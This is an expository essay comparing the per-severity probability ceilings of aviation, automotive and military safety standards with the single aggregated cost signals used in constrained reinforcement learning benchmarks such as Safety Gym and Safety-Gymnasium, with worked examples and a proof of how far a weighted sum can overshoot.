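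But ISO 26262 doesn't set such a ceiling. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes the standard's treatment of risk as implicit, because engineers grade the three factors and look up a level without writing down a probability of harm. The targets don't fit a single ceiling well either, because levels B and C share the same target. And most of a level's requirements concern the design and testing process, which has no failure rate to measure.

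A learned driving policy may brake too late even when every component works. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which arise because a system's specification or performance is inadequate. It requires the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria and judge the estimated risk against them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of an upper bound on the crash rate for each severity class. This is very close to an aviation ceiling, except that the manufacturer has to choose the numbers.

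### Counting crashes by severity

Severity classes can also describe crashes after they happen, without setting a limit for any class. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used the ISO classes to report every contact between Waymo's self-driving cars and anything else over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained operator sat behind the wheel for all but 65,000 of those miles. Whenever the operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if left alone and included any simulated collision in the count.

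| | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contacts | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Simulated contacts | 16 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 30 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 47 |

In this tally, an S1 collision has at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury. Waymo estimated that chance from the change in speed and the direction of the impact. Thirteen of the 17 more serious collisions happened only in simulation, so a count of real collisions would have missed them. The total of 47 is even less informative, because it would be the same if every contact had been life-threatening.

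The two columns of zeros are weak evidence. If severe crashes arrive independently at a steady rate, 6.1 million miles without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per two million miles. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. The distance driven could show that minor contacts were rare, but it was far too short to give a useful estimate of the death rate.

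Waymo has since driven many more miles, and its later public figures count crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or worse. These groups overlap because a crash with a serious injury also counts as one with any reported injury.

The tally also includes collisions that the car could hardly have avoided. In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. A cost signal that recorded 1 for every contact would penalise the driving policy for these collisions too.

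### What is peculiar to aviation

The aviation, military and automotive schemes all assess hazards one at a time, so a manufacturer can't use excellent brakes to justify a less reliable airbag. None of the schemes adds bruises and deaths together and checks the total. If a hazard becomes more severe and nothing else changes, the requirements in all three stay the same or become stricter. All three also require more rigorous development when software hazards are severe.

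The aviation table is the only one in which the severity class alone sets a maximum probability. A military engineer also needs to know how likely the mishap is, and an official then decides whether to accept the risk. A car engineer also needs to know exposure and controllability, which lead to either a limit on hardware failures or no limit. Aviation also uses a fixed unit, the flight hour, so figures from different manufacturers are comparable.

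Safety engineering therefore does not always give each severity class its own probability ceiling. But engineers in all three industries keep severe hazards separate from minor ones, which is enough to cast doubt on using a single cost for every hazard. A designer who wants separate budgets for a car or a weapon will have to choose the numbers, because neither standard supplies them. The aviation table already supplies all four numbers for an aircraft, so it is the best one for testing an aggregate cost.

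## One weighted sum tested against four ceilings

A designer can weight each severity class in an aggregate cost, so that a crash adds far more to the total than a moment of discomfort. Whether a limit on the total then keeps every class under its ceiling depends on the weights and the budget.

Write p_i for the rate of harm in class i and b_i for the ceiling of that class, with i running from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic). The controller still has one failure condition per class, and an episode still lasts an hour. The aviation table requires

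p_i ≤ b_i for every i.

A summed cost with weights w_i and budget d requires

w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3 + w_4 p_4 ≤ d.

The weight w_i is the cost of one event in class i, so the ratio w_i/w_j is the number of class j events that have the same total cost as one class i event.

### Four candidate policies

The comparison below is a new calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the manufacturer has four trained policies and must choose one to use on every flight. It will choose the policy with the highest reward among those that pass the safety test.

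| Policy | Reward | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 × 10^-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 12 | 8 × 10^-4 | 8 × 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-8 | 8 × 10^-10 |
| W | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10^-9 |
| Y | 14 | 1 × 10^-4 | 0 | 0 | 8 × 10^-4 |

Policy Y crashes once every 1,250 hours on average, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would lose eight a day. The next table gives each policy's total under two sets of weights and shows which policy the manufacturer would end up with.

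| Test | X | Z | W | Y | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, budget 10^-3 | 0.0009 | 0.00081 | 3.5 × 10^-9 | 0.0009 | Y |
| Weights 1/b_i, budget 1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 800,000.1 | X |
| Weights 1/b_i, budget 4 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 800,000.1 | W |
| The four ceilings | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Z |

With equal weights, every harm counts as 1. All four policies meet a budget of 10^-3, even though it limits all harms together to the rate that the table allows for minor failures alone. Of the four, Y has the highest reward. X and Y each cause nine harmful events per 10,000 hours, but eight of Y's nine are crashes.

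With equal weights, no budget, however tight, would lead the manufacturer to choose Z. W's total is so small that any budget that allows Z also allows W, and W earns more.

The weights 1/b_i are more promising. Each class then contributes p_i/b_i, the fraction of its ceiling that the policy uses. The weights are 10^3, 10^5, 10^7 and 10^9, so one crash adds as much to the sum as a million minor failures, and Y's total is very large.

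With these weights and a budget of 1, any policy that passes the test meets every ceiling, because four fractions that add up to at most 1 must each be at most 1. But the test also rejects many policies that meet every ceiling, including Z, which stays 20% below each one. Four fractions drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a 1 in 24 chance of adding up to a total within the budget.

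A budget of 4 accepts every policy that complies with the table, but it also accepts W, which crashes 3.5 times as often as the crash ceiling allows. A budget of 3.3 would happen to select Z here, but it would reject a policy that reached 90% of every ceiling and accept one that crashed 3.3 times as often as allowed and did no other harm.

The rule that every flight must use the same policy has a small effect on the results. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the achievable combinations of long-run averages form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, so any blend of two achievable results is also achievable. If the manufacturer could choose a policy at random before each flight, it could use W on about 7% of flights and Z on the rest. The average crash rate would then be exactly at the ceiling, and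 the average reward would rise from 12 to 12.07. Mixing would change the other selections by a similarly small amount or not at all.

### How far a sum must overshoot

W passed because the budget of 4 was loose enough to accept every compliant policy. Better weights could not have prevented this kind of overshoot. If a policy can achieve any combination of rates, a weighted sum that accepts every compliant combination of n classes must also accept a policy that puts some class at n or more times its ceiling.

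To prove this, start with the compliant policy that has every rate exactly at its ceiling. The sum must accept it, so

w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + … + w_n b_n ≤ d.

Let s_i = w_i b_i / d be the share of the budget that class i uses at its ceiling. The n shares add up to at most 1, so at least one class, k, has a share of at most 1/n.

Now take a policy that causes harm only in class k. It meets the budget as long as w_k p_k ≤ d, which is the same as

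p_k ≤ b_k / s_k.

Since s_k is at most 1/n, the right-hand side is at least n times b_k, so the sum allows a rate of n times the ceiling in class k. If class k has a weight of zero, the sum doesn't limit its rate.

The weights 1/b_i with a budget of n keep the overshoot as small as possible. They give every class a share of exactly 1/n, so no class can exceed n times its ceiling. Multiplying all the weights and the budget by the same number changes nothing. Any other choice that accepts every compliant policy gives some class a smaller share, which allows that class a larger overshoot.

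The weighted sum could limit crashes more tightly in practice if some combinations of rates are not achievable. If every controller that crashed more often also shook its passengers far more often, the cost of the shaking might use up the budget before the crash rate reached four times its ceiling. A designer would need evidence of this link before relying on it.

The next table applies the result to three sets of weights. Each budget is the smallest that accepts every compliant policy.

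| Weights, from minor to catastrophic | Budget | Highest crash rate accepted | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00101 | 1.01 × 10^-3 | About 1,010,000 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.00111 | 1.11 × 10^-6 | About 1,110 |
| 1, 100, 10^4, 10^6 | 0.004 | 4 × 10^-9 | 4 |

Equal weights remove the distinction between severity classes. When every class is at its ceiling, the minor class uses 99% of the budget and the catastrophic class uses about a millionth. The sum therefore enforces the minor ceiling to within about 1% and applies nearly the same limit to crashes.

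In the middle row, each class has ten times the weight of the next less severe class. The ceilings fall by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity, so the weights fall short of matching them by a further factor of ten each time. The last row uses the weights 1/b_i again, divided by 1,000 so that a minor failure has a weight of 1.

A common criticism of expected-cost budgets is that a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a training method that is sensitive to rare bad outcomes, raises this objection. *BCPPO* (2026), which also proposes a training method, points out that a policy that incurs no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest meets the budget whenever 0.05 × L is within it. How bad this is depends on L. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, the policy may crash in one episode out of twenty. If a crash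 costs a million and the budget is 0.004, it may crash in at most four episodes out of a billion. The policy can still offset crashes with safe runs, but good weights limit the effect to a factor of four instead of a million.

A factor of four isn't large by aviation standards, since the FAA's leeway for estimates is a factor of two for major failures and three for hazardous and catastrophic ones. Manufacturers don't have to calculate the probability of minor failures. If the sum leaves those out, n is 3, and each class can reach three times its ceiling under the best weights. That matches the leeway for hazardous and catastrophic failures but exceeds the leeway for major ones.

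Shifting some weight onto major failures would not quite solve this. To stay within the leeway, the major class would need at least 1/2 of the budget and each of the others at least 1/3, which adds up to 7/6. The comparison also favors the sum, because a manufacturer that aimed for triple the ceiling would use up an allowance meant for errors in its estimate. However, the sum lets a class reach three times its ceiling only if the aircraft does no other harm.

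Even with well-chosen weights, however, the factor grows with the length of the table, because n is the number of separate ceilings. If each class has one failure condition, n is four. The earlier controller with 100 ways to crash had 100 ceilings for crashes alone, so no choice of weights could have brought its factor below 100.

### Summing as a measure of expected harm

A defender of summing could treat the weighted sum as the standard and the table as the approximation, reversing the roles they have had so far. Suppose a minor failure does 1 unit of harm, a major one 100, a hazardous one 10^4 and a catastrophic one 10^6. With those weights, the sum is the expected harm per hour, so a budget on it limits what people care about.

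The aviation table fits this reading fairly well. The FAA describes its objective as an "inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity. On the assumed scale, each severity class contributes the same expected harm at its ceiling, 0.001 units per hour.

The expected harm is 0.0032 for Z and 0.0035 for W. W does about 9% more harm but earns a higher reward, so choosing it isn't obviously reckless. If W's crash rate were 3.1 × 10^-9, it would do less expected harm than Z and still earn more, but the table's ceilings would still rule it out. Someone who cared only about total harm would have no reason to accept that result.

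This view has a long history in risk analysis. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, criticised rules that set a maximum rate for accidents of each size, and recommended minimising average harm instead. For automated driving, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, similarly define risk as the expected severity of an event such as a collision. Severity depends on which parts of the vehicles meet and how fast they are moving, so a planner that limits this risk limits a weighted sum over many kinds of crash.

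The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the weights 1/b_i when a workplace contains several radioactive substances. Each substance has its own limit for when it is the only one present. The Commission's *Footnotes for radionuclide tables in 10 CFR Part 20 Appendix B* require the operator to divide each concentration by its limit and keep the sum at or below 1. Three substances at 40% of their limits would each be acceptable alone, but together they come to 1.2 and break the rule.

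The sum is better than separate ceilings here because the ratios measure the same kind of harm: the NRC bases most of its limits for air on the radiation dose each substance delivers inside the body. Ten substances at their separate limits could deliver ten times the intended dose. The same argument would apply to the flight controller if discomfort, injury and death were as interchangeable as doses of radiation. The table would then be too lax for a controller that came close to all four ceilings at once.

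Critics of summing can reply that a ceiling expresses something expected harm leaves out, such as a special aversion to disaster. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson discusses a definition by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney: of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the more catastrophic is the one with more deaths at a lower probability. By this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, but a cost signal that counted deaths would have the same expected value for both.

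But this only partly supports the critic's case. Someone who considers a large disaster worse than the same number of scattered deaths can give it a larger weight, and the result is still a sum. They need a ceiling only if, beyond some point, they refuse to accept more risk of disaster for any amount of comfort or reward. As Stefánsson points out, a person who maximises expected utility never refuses like this. They would risk any disaster for a high enough chance of something slightly better than the present state.

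Philosophers disagree about whether refusing is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion and goods with no common measure among four major challenges to it. If deaths and discomfort have no common measure, then no exchange rate between them is correct, and the scale of 1, 100, 10^4 and 10^6 has no basis other than the ceilings it came from.

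In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed studies of how people judge social risks and found more evidence against public aversion to disaster than for it.

The aviation ceilings don't clearly express a considered view of disaster. A hazardous failure that kills one person may occur at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, which is 10^-7 expected deaths per hour. A crash that kills 200 may occur at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, which is 2 × 10^-7 expected deaths per hour, twice as many. Measured by expected deaths, the catastrophic ceiling is stricter only for crashes that kill fewer than 100 people. Its value came from an accident record and a guess about the number of failure conditions, so it would be surprising if it matched anyone's considered view.

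The law is a better reason to keep the ceilings separate. The regulation requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, and fewer minor failures cannot offset more catastrophic ones. A controller that crashed at 3.5 times the ceiling would not comply even if its passengers were never uncomfortable. Limiting expected harm may therefore be a reasonable goal for society but the wrong test for certifying an aircraft.

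### One number that reproduces the table

Adding is not the only way to reduce four rates to one number. The manufacturer could take the largest of the four ratios,

r = max p_i / b_i,

and accept a policy if r is at most 1. This is exactly the same test as the table, since the largest ratio is at most 1 only when all of them are. It gives 0.9 for X, 0.8 for Z, 3.5 for W and 800,000 for Y, so the manufacturer selects Z.

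However, no cost signal can rank policies by their largest ratio, because that ratio is not an additive cost. One policy might cause minor failures at exactly their ceiling and do no other harm, while another crashes at exactly the ceiling for crashes and does no other harm. Both have a largest ratio of 1. If the manufacturer tosses a coin before each flight to decide which policy to use, both rates halve and the largest ratio falls to 0.5. A cost signal that ranked policies by this ratio would have to give the two policies the same expected total and the coin toss a lower one. That is impossible, because the coin toss's expected total is the average of the other two.

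Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove a much more general result. If a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards, and any single reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum can rank policies by the lowest of their totals, unless the same reward is lowest for every policy. The same is true of ranking them by one reward once another has reached a threshold, apart from a few trivial cases. A simulator therefore can't report the largest ratio as a cost at each step, so the training method has to keep the four costs separate and compare them.

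Risk analysts have long used the largest ratio, though some of them object to it. An FN-criterion line sets a maximum rate C(n) for accidents that kill at least n people. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show that checking a system against such a line amounts to dividing its actual rate of these accidents by C(n) for every n and looking only at the largest result. They repeat two objections that Evans and Verlander raised in 1997.

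One objection is that the largest ratio leaves out relevant information. Z has a lower largest ratio than X, so it would rank as safer, even though X never injures anyone and Z sometimes crashes. This is a good reason not to rank policies by their largest ratio, but it doesn't count against using the ratio to decide which policies pass and another criterion to choose among them.

The other objection, which they consider more serious, is that the test can give inconsistent results when two systems are combined. In their example, one system kills ten people per accident and has 0.1 accidents a year, while the other kills 100 per accident and has 0.01 accidents a year. With a criterion of C(n) = 1/n, both score exactly 1, which makes them just tolerable. If the criterion doubles to cover both systems, a consistent test should find the pair just tolerable too, but the pair scores 0.55.

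More troubling, a fleet can meet the aviation ceilings even when each of its controllers fails them. Suppose one controller causes only minor failures, at 1.9 times their ceiling, and another causes only crashes, at 1.9 times theirs. If each flies half of the fleet's hours, the fleet's average rates are 0.95 times their ceilings, and it passes. The sum of the ratios would be 1.9 for each controller and for the fleet, so a budget on the sum would never approve a mixture of two controllers that it had rejected.

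Such mixtures arise in training. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, trained a policy to assign storage containers to people and robots in simulated warehouses. Their method's guarantee covers the average of many policies, and they warn that individual policies may still break the constraints. For example, a vehicle that should stay in a safe lane could veer left under one policy and right under the next, and its average position would look safe.

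Whether the result for the two flight controllers is an inconsistency depends on what the ceilings are for. If they limit what happens across a fleet, the mixed fleet meets all four and there is nothing to correct. If they are meant to keep every dangerous controller out of the air, the manufacturer should test each controller separately. Evans and Høj's argument works best when all harms are amounts of one quantity, such as deaths, because the harm two systems do together is then a single total that is either tolerable or not.

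### When no crash appears in testing

All of these tests assume that the manufacturer knows the four rates. In practice the manufacturer has to estimate them, and a sum can hide how little the manufacturer knows about the worst class.

A fifth policy causes minor failures at a rate of 8 × 10^-4 and crashes at a rate of 10^-7, which is 100 times the ceiling for crashes. With weights 1/b_i, its true total is 0.8 + 100 = 100.8, far above a budget of 4. The manufacturer tests it for a million simulated hours, in which the expected number of crashes is 0.1. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(-0.1), or about 90%.

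In that case the estimated total is about 0.8, and the policy appears to be well within its budget. The usual margin of error makes the estimate more misleading, because it reflects only the events that happened to occur. The manufacturer will have seen about 800 minor failures, which gives a narrow but wrong 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86.

If one crash occurs, the estimated crash rate is one in a million, which is 1,000 times the ceiling, so it adds 1,000 to the total. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would average the true value of 100.8, but no single test could give a figure close to it. About nine in ten would give a total near 0.8, and the rest would give 1,000 or more.

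A separate entry for crashes at least shows readers how uncertain the crash rate is. If the true rate were μ, the probability of no crash in T hours would be e^(-μT), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3/T. T hours without a crash therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who were reporting no deaths from new operations. For a million hours without a crash, the limit is 3 × 10^-6 per hour, or 3,000 times the ceiling, so the test has not shown the policy to be safe.

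Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that closing such a gap by running the software in real time is impractical. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the number of failure-free hours needed to support a given rate with 95% confidence. The four ceilings would require 3,000 hours for minor failures, 300,000 for major, 30 million for hazardous and 3 billion for catastrophic. A million failure-free hours would therefore be more than enough for minor and major failures but far too few for hazardous and catastrophic ones.

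Fast simulators on many machines can get through those hours sooner. But Ladkin also requires the inputs in testing to have the same distribution as the inputs in use, and he gives an example of how easily this goes wrong. Developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. A simulator that did not include jamming could have run for 3 billion hours without producing that failure.

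An analyst could correct the sum by entering the upper limit for each class in which nothing happened. For the fifth policy, after a million hours with only minor failures, the limits would add about 0.3 for major failures, 30 for hazardous ones and 3,000 for crashes, and the policy would clearly fail. The NRC is similarly cautious. If an operator knows which radioactive substances are in the air but not the concentration of every one, the whole mixture must meet the strictest limit for any of them. But to correct the sum, the analyst needs a list of the classes and a separate count for each. If the simulator outputs only the total, a million hours without a crash look the same whether crashes are impossible or merely rare.

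## Safety Gym: every unsafe contact counts as one

OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement learning, reports each kind of harm separately. But in their own 2019 experiments, its designers trained and judged every agent on a single total across all kinds of harm. Other researchers were still using a single total in 2026.

Ray and colleagues gave the benchmark three robots: one that slides on a plane, one with two driven wheels, and one with four legs. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Each pairing of robot and task has an easy version with nothing to avoid and two harder levels with safety requirements, for a total of 18 environments with such requirements. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout.

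| Object | Description | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground that the robot can drive through | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that represents something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Wrong button | Any button except the highlighted one | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | Touching it |

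At each step, the software outputs a cost for each kind of harm the designer restricts. It also outputs an aggregate cost, which is either the sum of these costs or 1 whenever any of them is positive. The benchmark uses the second option. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint", which limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to 25, or one step in forty.

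This choice carried over to other software. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to another training library, keeps seven separate costs as extra information but includes only the aggregate in the agent's training signal.

### What the aggregate leaves out

Only hazards count in six of the 18 environments, those at the first harder level of the goal and push tasks. The other 12 merge two or three kinds of harm. The button tasks, for example, combine hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. Three possible steps in a button task show the effect of merging them.

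| What the robot does in one step | Hazard cost | Gremlin cost | Sum | Aggregate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through a hazard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hits a gremlin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hits a gremlin inside a hazard | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The aggregate is the same in all three rows, so you can't tell from it what the robot did. It is also the same for a light touch and a full-speed collision. Once the robot is inside a hazard, hitting a gremlin in the same step adds no cost, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid the gremlin.

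The aggregate does provide some protection. Write J_i for the expected number of steps with harm of kind i, and J for the expected number of steps with any harm. Then, for every i,

J_i ≤ J ≤ J_1 + J_2 + … + J_k.

A budget of 25 therefore keeps every kind of harm to at most 25 steps per episode. But the limit is the same for every kind, as with equal weights in a sum. A designer who wanted at most one step of gremlin contact per episode would have to cut the budget to 1, which would also limit time inside hazards to one step.

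As with the shaking cabin, the cost counts steps, not events, so staying in one hazard for 25 steps uses as much of the budget as 25 separate one-step collisions.

### Equal sums and equal risk

Ray and colleagues argued for a measure called the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. In support, they wrote that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". They preferred the cost rate to a measure that counts only the cost above the budget, because such a measure ignores harm that occurs within the budget.

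For that purpose the statement is reasonable, particularly where only hazards count, since forty steps inside hazards are probably about twice as risky as twenty. Across different kinds of harm, it is true only if a step of each kind is equally bad. Nothing in the benchmark establishes that, and a designer who used gremlins to represent pedestrians would reject the assumption.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a training run whose cost swings up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady one, even though they considered the unstable run clearly less desirable.

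### Results in 18 environments

The experiments compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, standard methods that change a policy in small steps, ignored the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a multiplier on the cost, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculated its penalty from scratch at each update. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, with three random seeds for each environment.

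Ray and colleagues divided each result by PPO's result in the same environment so that they could average over such different tasks. In the next table, "violation" is the final policy's excess over the budget divided by PPO's excess. If PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per episode against a budget of 25, its excess would be 100, and a violation of 0.026 would mean an average of 27.6 unsafe steps.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
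|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The averages include some near-total failures at the task. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054.

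None of these figures shows which harms the agents stopped causing. Suppose that in a button task PPO averages 100 steps inside hazards and 10 steps touching gremlins, never both at once. A constrained agent might cut the hazard steps to 5 but double the gremlin steps to 20. Its total would be 25, which is the limit, so its violation would be zero. Training could easily produce such an agent if avoiding hazards reduced reward only a little and avoiding gremlins reduced it a lot. Anyone who reran the experiments could check for this, because the software outputs the separate costs.

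### Why researchers might prefer one number

A single cost makes algorithms easy to compare. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that broke the budget below any agent that met it. Between two agents that met it, the better one had a higher return or a lower cost rate and was at least as good on the other measure. If each kind of harm had its own cost rate, one agent would often have a lower rate for gremlins but a higher rate for vases than another, and ranking them would require deciding how many vase contacts are as bad as one gremlin contact.

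With one budget, nobody has to invent severities for simulated objects, either. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, describes unsafe behaviour in it as "running into clutter", and it is hard to say how much worse one piece of clutter is than another.

A single budget may also make training easier. With several budgets, a Lagrangian method has to adjust several multipliers together and usually has to learn to predict several future costs. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that their method, which merges any number of violation signals into one constraint, needs only one multiplier. A merged signal is also positive more often than any of its parts, which gives the agent more examples to learn from.

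These are good reasons for a benchmark that compares algorithms. But a low total is not good evidence that a particular robot is safe, because judging that requires knowing what the robot hits.

### The same limit in later work

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved Safety Gym to newer software and added robots, tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Its problem definition allows any number of costs, each with its own limit, but its experiments use one limit of 25 per environment, even in new tasks that restrict how fast a simulated animal may run.

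One new task requires a robotic hand to keep two joints of its forefinger between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees and a third between −10 and 10 degrees. The cost is 1 whenever any joint is out of range, so one joint that is out by one degree incurs the same cost as all three joints at their extremes.

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes finer distinctions. The cost of a hazard grows as the robot gets closer to the centre of the circle, while touching a pillar has a fixed cost. The *FreeGeom* page lists separate costs for touching a vase and for moving it. These distinctions disappear if the environment then converts every positive cost to 1, as Safety Gym's benchmark does. If it adds the costs instead, the cost of a hazard relative to a pillar depends on the size of the circle. With a radius of 0.2 and both cost settings at 1, a step at the centre of a hazard would cost 0.2, so five such steps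 would equal one step touching a pillar.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the hardest goal task has ten hazards and ten vases. With the wheeled robot, Ji and colleagues found that PPO averaged a cost of about 216 per episode and PPO-Lagrangian about 17, although PPO-Lagrangian lost 98% of the reward. Like the 2019 results, the published result does not separate the cost of hazards from the cost of vases.

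*AutoCost* (2023) describes costs of 0 or 1 as the usual choice in recent work. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym with more algorithms, robots and types of constraint. Later papers have questioned parts of the convention. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measure how long violations last, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the budget to zero. But these papers, and the one by Milosevic and colleagues, still use a single cost in their benchmark experiments.

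| Work | Cost | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | 1 for any unsafe step | 25 |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | One cost per environment, sometimes covering several requirements | 25 |
| Eckel and colleagues, 2024 | One cost, in tasks with one kind of harm each | 25 in Safety-Gymnasium, 5 in their own shorter task |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2025 | Safety-Gymnasium's single cost | 0, with an extra test of older methods at 15 |
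| Milosevic and colleagues, 2026 | Safety-Gymnasium's single cost | 25 |

Milosevic and colleagues also trained simulated human bodies to walk. They set no cumulative budget, but added together violations of limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. They argue that such violations often do not work like a "transferable budget", because they show that the gait is getting worse at that moment. The same objection applies to a safety budget that lets an agent cause more of one harm if it causes less of another.

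### The longest run of unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues object that an expected total cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. In their example, two paths through a forbidden area have similar total costs, but they consider one more harmful because its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is eight, compared with three on the other.

Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is meant for judging agents during training. For each episode, it divides the longest run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. It then takes the largest result in each batch of episodes and averages over batches:

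EMCC = E[max over episodes in the batch of (longest unsafe run ÷ episode length)].

The measure can distinguish between agents that have the same cost rate. In the hardest version of a task where the agent must approach the centre of a forbidden circle, CPO and another algorithm, WCSAC, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Episodes in this task last up to 50 steps, so these figures correspond to runs of about 10 and 25 steps.

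A low EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had some of the lowest values late in training because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden area. This took about nine steps, which gives an EMCC of about 0.18 but a total cost of nine, well above the limit of five. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the total cost.

EMCC measures severity only if longer violations are worse. That assumption is plausible for a cleaning robot in a room it should stay out of, but it fails for a crash, which may last a single step and would score lower than a few seconds in a puddle.

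### How cost builds up over an episode

The violation-depth profile, which Milosevic and colleagues introduced, describes how much cost a policy has accumulated by different points in an episode. Write G_t for the total cost up to step t, and choose a step T at random, with later steps less likely because of discounting. Apart from a constant factor, the profile is

P(G_T ≥ b)

for every amount of cost b. The area under this curve equals the expected discounted total cost, so the profile contains everything that an ordinary budget limits and more.

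For example, one policy might always have a cost of 10 at the chosen step, while another has a cost of 1,000 with 1% probability and no cost otherwise. Both average 10, so they count the same against a budget. But the profile at b = 100 is 0 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second.

Milosevic and colleagues use the profile to predict where their training method will succeed. In this method, each violation reduces the weight of all later rewards, much as if the episode might end there. They prove that this controls the ordinary total cost if the profile has a particular exponential shape and starting height. The benchmark profiles closest to this form were those for two running robots. The profile had the wrong starting height in a button task with the wheeled robot, where a version of the method with fixed settings either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. For one goal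 task, they could not make a clear prediction from the profile.

The profile resembles the FN-criterion lines that risk analysts use, but an FN line concerns the size of a single accident, while "depth" here is the cost accumulated from all violations. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a thousand steps in a hazard and a thousand collisions with gremlins have the same depth. Giving a crash a cost of 1,000 would help only partly, since a thousand brief contacts with vases would still reach the same depth as one crash.

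### Should the budget be zero?

Wagner and colleagues accept positive cost budgets for wear or battery use, where some cost is normal, but reject them for serious harm. They argue that when any cost means a catastrophic failure, no amount is acceptable, and that using a limit such as 25 confuses the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm.

A zero budget has a useful mathematical property. If no cost is ever negative and every weight is positive, then

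w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + … + w_k J_k ≤ 0

only when every J_i is zero. The weights no longer matter, so an aggregate cost accepts exactly the same policies as separate budgets of zero. No agent can trade one harm for another, because the agent may not cause any harm at all. The price is that a scratched vase becomes as unacceptable as an injured person.

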